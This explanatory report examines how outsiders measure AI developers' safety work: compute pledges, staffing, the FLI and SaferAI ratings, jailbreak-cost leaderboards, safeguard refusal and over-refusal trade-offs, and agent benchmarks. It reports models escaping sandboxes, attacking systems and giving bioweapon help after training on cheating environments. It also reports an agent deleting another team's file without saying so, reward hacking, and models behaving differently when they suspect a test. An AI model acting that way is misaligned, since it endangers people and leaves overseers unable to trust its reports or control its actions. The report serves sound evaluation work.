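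Researchers have to study effects to find means–ends decoupling. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) likewise calls for research on corporate social responsibility to shift from whether companies carry out their programmes to how those programmes affect society and the environment. In one experiment of this sort, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would give advice on making bioweapons if that satisfied a grader. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

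This test is better evidence than a record of reviews, because it connects the bad environments that reviewers are supposed to remove with the behaviour that people fear. It does not show how much harm the actual reviews prevented, because Anthropic concentrated the bad environments in a single training run, whereas an unreviewed run would mix them with many harmless ones. Anthropic also designed the test, ran it and interpreted the results.

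### Shares of computing power and budget

Since experiments like this are rare, outsiders often ask what a company puts into safety. Spending, staff and computing power are proxies, which are measurable substitutes for something one can't measure directly. They are useful because a company can commit to them in advance, an accountant can in principle check them, and nobody has to wait for a disaster to measure them. Very low figures are also informative, because a team without computer chips can't run large experiments however good its ideas are.

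In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than humans, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team less than a year later. Six people familiar with the team's work said that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that senior managers routinely rejected its requests for computing power beyond its quarterly allocations (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power.

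One of Kahn's sources said the company had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the promise, the team might have expected 20 units a year or only five. The 20% was also based on a total fixed in 2023. If the company's computing power had doubled every year, five units would have fallen from 5% of it in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

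The small early allocations arguably did not strictly break OpenAI's promise, since the four years had barely begun, but the company then dissolved the team that would have used the later ones. The roughly 25 people who remained moved to other parts of the company. The pledge was a weak measure of OpenAI's commitment to safety. For most of a year, outsiders could cite a precise-looking figure, while the people doing the work did not know what it meant and said they received nothing like it. It is harder to say how much a full allocation would have improved safety. The team published experiments on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to a source, the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

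In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made a broader proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. That figure is a judgement about priorities, not an estimate of how much money would bring the risk down to a given level. Setting a minimum share would, however, keep safety research from falling behind as a company's budget grows.

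Safety's share of the research budget can also mislead. If a developer raises its research budget from $3 billion to $6 billion while the safety share falls from a third to a quarter, its safety spending rises from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Whether that is progress depends on how much more dangerous the extra $2.5 billion of other spending makes its models. The share also depends on what counts as safety work. After OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, the company's leaders said they wanted more emphasis on testing the models they were developing and less on theoretical approaches for future ones. If all such testing counted as safety work, reported safety spending could rise sharply even if research on controlling future systems had stopped.

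The most specific recent spending figures are for running costs. Amodei puts Anthropic's filters at nearly 5% of the cost of answering users in some models, and Constantin puts OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% extra computing power. Neither figure includes salaries or research, and adding them would not show what a typical developer spends, because they measure different activities against different bases. The 20% for monitoring present models is also different from the 20% that OpenAI once promised to Superalignment, which was for research on future models.

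### Staff and published research

Anthropic's transfer of staff in 2026 is among the largest that a developer has quantified. It began in April, before the incidents that the company disclosed in July. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training for safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* described the company at the end of August as "seconding" the 150 engineers, as if the move were just starting. Anthropic said the transfer was temporary and most teams had already met their criteria for returning.

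If all 150 engineers had stayed for three months, they would have done about 38 person-years of work, as much as 38 permanent employees do in one year. Some of that work went into reliability and privacy, which customers value but which may do little to prevent severe harm. The figure shows that Anthropic was willing to delay products, which is a real sacrifice, but it doesn't show how large the company's safety staff is now or what share of the workforce it represents.

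Hiring figures need similar care because they don't show how many people work on safety. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its database of AI incidents, reported that Anthropic was seeking 32 safety and security specialists in July 2026. Some of those vacancies may have been to replace people who had left, and others may have stayed empty. Anthropic later moved dozens of employees to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards when it delayed its next model, but that figure likewise counts people changing jobs, not the total working in those areas.

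A headcount of safety staff would depend on how a company organises its teams. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI would fold the Superalignment team into its broader research efforts. The team's headcount would then fall to zero even if every member carried on with the same work. The headcount could also stay the same while the work suffered. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman. Hiring eight others would restore the headcount, but not necessarily the experience or influence. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough standing to argue successfully for computing power.

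Headcount also means little unless we know how much work there is to do. Provan puts the usual ratio in hazardous industries at one safety professional for every 100 to 500 other staff, so most work happens without a safety professional watching. At an AI developer, machines and automated pipelines produce much of the work that needs checking, which makes the ratio of safety professionals to other staff even less informative. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. If the number of reviewers had stayed the same, a smaller share would have been properly checked each month.

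Published research is easier for outsiders to count. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. That is good evidence that researchers as a whole were publishing much more about other topics, but weak evidence about any one developer. Companies keep some findings to themselves, and Anthropic says only that it shares "some" of its research on emergent risks. It is also debatable which papers count as safety research. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models less likely to give harmful answers and also made them much better products, so a paper on the method could count as safety research, product research or both. A developer could also increase its share of safety papers by publishing fewer papers on other topics.

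Suppose a developer announces that its safety staff has grown from 100 to 200. The new people may be finding faults that the others had no time to look for, and the company may be fixing them. They may instead be writing documents that change nothing, which Provan and Rae call safety clutter. Provan once came across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. Or the company may have moved 100 privacy and reliability engineers into a department with "safety" in its name, without changing anyone's work. The announcement would be the same in each case, so an outsider would also need to know where the new people came from, what they did before, and which faults the company has since found and fixed.

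Developers can also use fewer resources on safety because their safety work has improved. By Anthropic's figures, the newer version of its biological-weapons filter is harder to break than the old one but needs about 96% less extra computing power. Measured by computing power, the company's effort on the safeguard fell. A rule that required developers to use a fixed share of their computing power for safety would have given Anthropic a reason to keep the old filter or to find another safety use for the computing power it saved.

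## Expert ratings of companies' safety practices

The amount of money and staff a company devotes to safety doesn't show outsiders whether it uses them well. Some organisations therefore have experts judge what developers have published about their safety work, and publish the judgements as scores. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers companies' safety practices as a whole in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management, scores only the companies' frontier safety frameworks.

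### The AI Safety Index

The institute publishes its index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, it chose 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (how well a company is preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators range from a model's results on safety benchmarks to the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy.

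The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters it might not have made public. They then sorted the evidence by indicator and gave it to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager.

Each expert read the evidence for the domains in their field, decided how much each indicator mattered, and gave every company one letter grade per domain, rather than adding up points for each indicator. The institute converted the letters into numbers (an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F 0), averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. A good whistleblowing policy therefore affects a company's score only through the experts' overall impression of the company's governance,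 and nobody outside the panel can calculate by how much.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
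| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

These figures come from the institute's table. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* swaps two companies, ranking DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. The overall letter grades appear to be rounded down, so Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, although one sentence in the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+.

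Low grades for existential safety reduced every company's average. The best was a D+, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Reviewers also found gaps in how the leading companies assess risk. No company had run a trial with human subjects on the flagship model the institute rated, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had already been using the model widely for some time when outside testers finished their work.

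In the index, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate protections before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, the institute says, Anthropic will only consider a pause, and its actions will depend partly on its competitors. One reviewer thought this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions.

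This finding is more solid than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies, even if they disagree with the panel's grading standards.

### SaferAI's study of safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues first published their study in December 2025 and later revised it. They examined the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised to publish one at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, and had done so. They ignored system cards and research papers, partly because a practice described in an old paper may since have stopped, whereas a framework is a formal commitment to continuing work.

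Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (putting protections in place), and governance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately used an aspirational standard, and they note that risk management is much newer in AI than in the industries they borrowed from.

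They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion. Amazon, for example, describes its information security over nearly three pages, and Anthropic was the only company to tie the frequency of its tests both to fixed intervals and to increases in computing power. The combined score would be 54%, although the paper's summary still gives 51% because it uses a lower figure for one of the four dimensions. A typical company could therefore triple its score by making commitments that its competitors have already made, but it would still fall well short of the standard.

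### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

Much of the study is about two kinds of measurement that Stelling and colleagues think a framework should include. A key risk indicator is a proxy for how much risk a model poses, such as its score on a test of dangerous knowledge. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well a protection works, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed.

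A framework should set one threshold for a model's capabilities and another for the safeguards against misuse, and join them in an if-then commitment. For example, a company might decide that once a model can guide a novice through the main steps of making a weapon, no more than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed. If the company can't meet the safeguard threshold, it should halt development or deployment until it can. It should also model how the harm could come about and use this to explain why meeting the threshold would keep the remaining risk within the limit it has set.

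The frameworks come closest to this on the risk side. OpenAI gives a fairly precise threshold for models that speed up AI research: a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

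The frameworks are weaker on controls. No company scored above 10% for numerical thresholds on its safeguards against misuse. None of the twelve frameworks set a figure for judging, for instance, whether the 4.4% success rate of jailbreaks against Anthropic's original filter was low enough. No company fully justified its pairs of thresholds either, which is unsurprising because most had barely defined the limit that the pairs were meant to keep risk within.

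One criterion the researchers used to score a company's framework was whether it described, at least qualitatively, how well safeguards against misuse have to work. Anthropic's framework at the time had a series of protection levels. The third level required that attackers with realistic access and resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. The framework set no such standard for the fourth level.

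The researchers rated this on a scale of seven scores. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it and 25% if it addresses part of it in little detail. It gets 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for a thorough one with minor gaps, 90% for excellent treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. Anthropic got 50%. OpenAI got 75% because it set separate targets for resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and restricting access to vetted users. Meta got 10% because it spoke only of reducing risk to "moderate levels", without defining "moderate".

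One researcher proposed the score, and two others checked that it was consistent with other companies' scores. Anthropic's overall score for analysing and evaluating risk was 21%, a weighted average of this score and its scores on the other criteria.

A reader can verify that the fourth level had no standard, but whether that gap is important or minor is a matter of opinion, and that judgment could make the difference between a score of 50% and 75%. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable people might disagree about such cases. They therefore publish the quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so that anyone who disagrees with a score can see which step they dispute.

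The Future of Life Institute addresses the same concern differently. It publishes the evidence its experts read and some of their comments, but keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can form their own view of a company but can't tell whether the experts agreed. A company's C could mean that every expert gave it a C, or that half gave it a B and half a D.

### How valid the ratings are

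The most important limitation of SaferAI's study, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that it assesses whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good or whether the company keeps it. A company could score well for having capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising outside audits and then hiring incompetent auditors. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, although it committed in its framework to sharing test results.

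Ratings can also understate a company's safety, since a company with strong internal practices will get a low score if its published framework lacks detail. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to make these practices public, so the lack of detail is itself a fault. That is reasonable if the aim is to hold companies to account, but it doesn't help show which company is safer.

The institute looks at more than frameworks, but it has a similar problem because it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are true. Its July report counted Anthropic's filters among the industry's "constructive attempts" at existential safety, a month before Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap. The institute also stopped collecting evidence for the report before the two highest-rated companies disclosed that July that their models had broken into other organisations'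 systems.

Even perfect information about a company's practices would not show whether those practices reduce harm. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between the median and the best current commitments could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". They offer no direct evidence for that assumption, though they note that many of their criteria had broad support in an earlier survey of experts.

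A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Risto Uuk and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts how effective 27 measures would be at reducing large-scale risks from AI. Three stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits of models before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that these would be effective in each of the four areas of risk the survey covered.

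The survey measured perceived effectiveness, which is useful for deciding what to try first. But experts can be badly wrong about effects that nobody has measured, as the forecasters were about the laboratory trial with novices. Agreement among 76 experts is also weaker evidence if they have all read the same few papers.

The weights are judgements too, and they can change who comes first. If governance counted half as much as each of the other three dimensions in SaferAI's study, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 32%. In the index, existential safety counts for a sixth of the total. The institute included it because prominent researchers consider planning for existential risks urgent, though it acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the topic. Without that category, Anthropic's other five letter grades would average 2.8, a B−.

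One way to check a rating is to see whether another rater reaches the same result. Five companies appear in both the index and SaferAI's study. The institute's grades for safety frameworks put them in the same order as SaferAI's scores, except that SaferAI puts Meta (21%) a point ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the ratings were independent, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for that domain and drew on its evidence. A third rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that AI Lab Watch also counts things like research output, whereas their own scores reward explicit commitments. They add that Google DeepMind's framework often states only what the company "may" do.

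The raters differ much more on how good the companies are. The institute's panel gave Anthropic's framework a B−, and SaferAI gave it 34%. They judged different versions by different standards, so both could be right, but their ratings give different impressions of whether the framework is good enough. The ratings are more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether any of them is safe enough.

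#### Survey answers and open models

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Part of their advantage comes from answering, which is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If the reviewers had weighted all ten equally, going from an F to an A+ on that indicator would have added about 0.07 to a company's overall score. That is small, but it is more than the 0.01 by which Z.ai, which answered, finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The same gain would also have raised xAI from an F to a D−. xAI had answered the survey in every previous edition of the index but did not in this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

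Answers can also raise a company's scores elsewhere in the ratings by giving reviewers something to credit, such as details of an unpublished whistleblowing policy. The institute admits that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety work. But a questionnaire can't explain most of the gap of more than two whole grades between Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that do more for safety also have more to report, so the link between answering and scoring well may largely reflect real differences in safety work.

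Mistral, a French developer, has a different objection to the index. According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, the company said the index was designed for closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Mistral releases many open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that the businesses using these models decide how to adjust and deploy them, and can build safety controls suited to their own situation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that he had expected more from a European company, and that Mistral had not answered the institute's survey despite being contacted many times.

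The objection has some force, and Tegmark's reply doesn't really address it. One indicator covers whether a developer prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is much harder once users have their own copy. But a lower score for open models on this indicator may reflect a real risk, since a developer can't repair or withdraw a copy that someone else already has.

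The objection also doesn't account for Mistral's last place. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai release many open-weight models too, and all three scored higher. A company that releases open models can still test for dangerous abilities before release, protect whistleblowers and publish a safety framework. Mistral promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework, and the institute reports that it still has none.

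#### Conflicts of interest, age and incentives

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and then scored it, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Even if the scoring wasn't lenient, a company that takes SaferAI's advice will do better on SaferAI's criteria, so G42's score is weaker evidence that the company is safer than its larger rivals.

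Ratings also go out of date quickly. The Anthropic policy that scored 34% dates from May 2025, and its score included credit for a promise to pause training, which the company has since weakened. SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the institute, so the study's figures are best treated as a baseline. Old scores are still useful because SaferAI keeps its criteria fixed, so a drop in a company's score can point to a commitment that the company has quietly weakened.

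The institute wants its index to put pressure on companies through their reputations, according to its two-page summary. Its website lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Some of these would be real improvements, but others, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, are easy to do on paper and may change little in practice. Stelling and colleagues warn that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to benefit their reputations.

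The institute's experts are less vulnerable to this than a fixed list of criteria is, because they are free to consider evidence beyond a company's documents. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising it. A researcher scoring only the written policy would have had to give Meta credit for it. But the experts' ratings depend on their judgement, and another panel with the same evidence might have decided that the policy mattered more.

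## Tests of whether safeguards work and what they cost

Experts who grade a company's documents have to trust the company to follow them. A tester can instead send the company's model a dangerous request and see whether it answers. These tests give the most reliable figures available on AI safety work, because the tester decides in advance what to ask and how to grade the answers, and can repeat the test on a competitor's model.

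### Three figures for one safeguard

A safeguard's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it stops. Its wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it stops (researchers also call this over-refusal). Its computing overhead is the extra computing power it needs, as a percentage of what the model would use without it. If a model needs 100 hours of chip time to answer a batch of questions and 105 hours with a filter on, the filter's overhead is 5%.

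The refusal rate means little without the wrongful refusal rate, because a model that refused everything would score 100% and be useless. A developer can also raise the refusal rate without making a filter any better at telling attackers from legitimate users. A typical filter scores how suspicious each request looks and blocks everything above a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off stops more attackers but also more legitimate users, such as chemistry students. The filter has clearly improved only if one of the two rates gets better and the other doesn't get worse.

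Scale AI's *Fortress* tests safeguards in areas that affect national security and public safety. It measures how much potentially harmful content a model produces and how often it refuses harmless requests. Experts wrote more than 1,000 harmful prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, and each has a harmless counterpart. A panel of language models scores the answers against a checklist specific to each prompt. Scale AI ranks models by their harmful-content score and shows the over-refusal score in brackets, so an overcautious model can rank first.

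### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

In *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced an index that combines the two rates into a single score. Four of the index's five evaluations come from public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse when users try common ways of getting round safeguards.

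The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. Both sets of requests concern the same types of harm. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the harms are so serious.

How much more they count can decide which model wins. Suppose that model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 92% and answers 92%. With an ordinary weighted average, their scores would be:

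| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 89 | 92 |
| Two thirds | 92 | 92 |
| Three quarters | 93.5 | 92 |

B ranks higher when the two rates count equally, but A ranks higher once refusals count for more than twice as much as answers.

A weight of two thirds is easier to judge by considering the people affected. Suppose each model receives a million requests like those in the test, and 100 of them are harmful. Model A answers two of the harmful requests and model B answers eight. But A also turns away about 120,000 more users with harmless requests than B, or 20,000 for each additional harmful answer it avoids. That might be well justified if the harmful answer would help someone build a biological weapon, and completely unjustified if it would help with a minor fraud.

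Artificial Analysis avoided some of these disagreements by restricting the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The index covers areas such as child safety, self-harm, offensive hacking, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement. It also leaves out data privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context. The company plans to add such areas later.

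This was a sensible place to start, because if people can't agree on which answers are correct, a score mostly reflects the views of whoever marked the test. But a buyer who sees a high "safety" score may not realise that it doesn't cover manipulation. The restriction also doesn't help settle the choice of weight, because people who agree that a request is harmful can still disagree about how many wrongful refusals to accept in order to stop it.

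The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services include. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without any separate filter, because a determined attacker could do the same. That seems fair for judging the risk from attackers, but it is less fair to a business that runs an open model behind a good filter of its own. Mistral made this complaint about the Future of Life Institute's ratings.

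### The price of breaking a safeguard

Percentages are hard to relate to what an attacker would have to do. The research non-profit FAR.AI instead estimates the cost of finding a reliable way past a model's safeguards. It announced its AI Security Leaderboard in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

Its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and built software to combine them. They then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models, in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

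| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be due to chance. The exact ratio is less certain because one search found no jailbreak, so the price of finding one there is unknown. If that search cost $14,200 and every attempt had the same small chance of success, it would fail about one time in twenty even if a jailbreak cost only about $4,700 on average. That would still be some 80 times the price for Grok.

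The price also depends on the attacker's expertise. On Grok, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks, while expert-guided search found 385 with half as many attacks. On Gemini the figures were 18 and 231. FAR.AI says its prices assume an attacker who has its software, and should be taken as a rough guide to difficulty. It did not test more complex and expensive attacks that adapt as they go, so its results don't certify that the two models that withstood its attacks are secure. It also did not measure how useful the answers would have been to a real attacker.

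The prices cover only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would do as well as Fable 5. Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks to reduce false alarms. Its result would be more informative alongside the rate at which it wrongly refused harmless requests in the same week.

The most useful finding may be that the failures were preventable. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class that other developers already defend against. The two models that withstood the attacks had several independent layers of protection, so an attack had to get past all of them at once. A developer with a poor result therefore knows roughly what to do next, which it could not learn from a grade of D+ for its policies.

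According to the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model", since an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. This is true only if the weakest model is capable enough for what the attacker wants, because otherwise the attacker still needs to break a better one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for cyberattacks that takes this into account. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the draft rates a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first point, which matters most, gets a zero if the attacker could do as well with existing tools, including other models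 with weaker safeguards.

This is a better guide to urgency than a count of jailbreaks, but an unchanged flaw in a company's safeguards becomes less severe on the scale when a competitor releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. The group is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

### How agents behave on ordinary tasks

A model can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it, by doing an ordinary job in the wrong way. Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes results on both this kind of harm and misuse in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

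One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

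OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, much closer to Astra than to Flash, so knowing who developed a model is a poor guide to how often it cheats. Small differences between the lowest rates mean little because, with 25 scenarios and five repeats, a rate of 0.8% may represent only a handful of runs. A few more instances of cheating could have raised Astra's rate above GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1%.

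The tracker's misuse benchmarks give the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are for a single attempt, and an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone seeking help with chemical weapons would have about an even chance of getting past Neon's safeguards within 12 attempts and Astra's within 50. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, which raises their odds, and developers ban accounts, which lowers them. Still, the calculation shows that a low success rate per attempt protects people mainly when something also limits the number of attempts.

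Attackers also vary widely in skill. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on a range of models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. The same models would have looked almost unbreakable to a tester who recruited only from the rest.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the companies it rates. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In its announcement of the tracker, Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published conflict-of-interest policy.

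Some signs suggest that business ties have not led to lenient treatment. Google DeepMind is a customer, and Gray Swan still published the 62.8%. NVIDIA helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, yet its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in the November competition. However, OpenAI has the closest tie and the best results, and outsiders can't fully check those results. Gray Swan publishes its results but, with good reason, keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Readers therefore have to trust Gray Swan about what the questions were.

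### Anthropic's filter before and after

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests about biological weapons and similar dangers, are an unusually clear case because the company has published separate figures for protection, wrongful refusals and computing use.

Anthropic's first prototype filter was very effective in testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. The next version protected slightly less well but refused far fewer requests, and its 2026 successor further reduced both refusals and the computing power used.

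The successor filter is clearly more efficient than the original. For a service that spends $100 million a year on computing to answer its users, the original would add $23.7 million and the successor about $1 million. In a million conversations, the original would cause about 3,800 extra refusals, and the successor would refuse about 500 requests. The refusal figures are imprecise, since the original filter's figure is based on only about 19 extra refusals in Anthropic's sample, but the computing cost fell so far that no plausible error could reverse the conclusion. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require deciding how strong a filter should be.

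Protection is harder to compare because the two filters were tested differently. Jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the original filter, in a test that used artificial attacks generated in bulk by a computer. People tested the successor by choosing their own methods and changing them when they failed, and they found a single high-risk vulnerability. Dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless, although Anthropic reports that the successor is harder to break.

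The original filter's history also shows how much a result can depend on the test. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version for a week. Four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This doesn't contradict the earlier tests, which used different people, questions and versions of the filter. But the discovery of a universal jailbreak within weeks shows that 3,000 hours of testing without one hadn't established that none existed.

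### Unknown attacks and recognisable tests

FAR.AI drew its attacks from techniques that were already public, and any fixed benchmark has a similar limit. A developer can prepare for the attacks it knows about, and the first person to discover a new one may not report it. In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) therefore treat a red-teaming result as evidence about the testers' search for attacks. How often attacks succeed depends on the attacker's knowledge, strategy and number of tries, so a result reported without these details is incomplete.

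A clean result is also weaker evidence after three days of testing than after three weeks, though a system card may report both as "no serious vulnerabilities found". According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and larger tests of security skills are becoming prohibitively expensive because they use so much computing power.

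A second difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic feared when its new models said more often that they suspected one. This matters much more for agents than for a separate filter, which gives the same text the same score whoever sent it. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of test scenarios may be honest, or it may cheat mainly when the situation looks real. Keeping the scenarios secret only partly helps, because a model can still notice that a scenario it has never seen looks artificial.

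### Safety scores that track general ability

A model's safety score may also rise only because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this by giving each of dozens of language models a single score for general ability. They combined each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using principal component analysis to find the weighting that best accounts for the differences between models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on ability, where a correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

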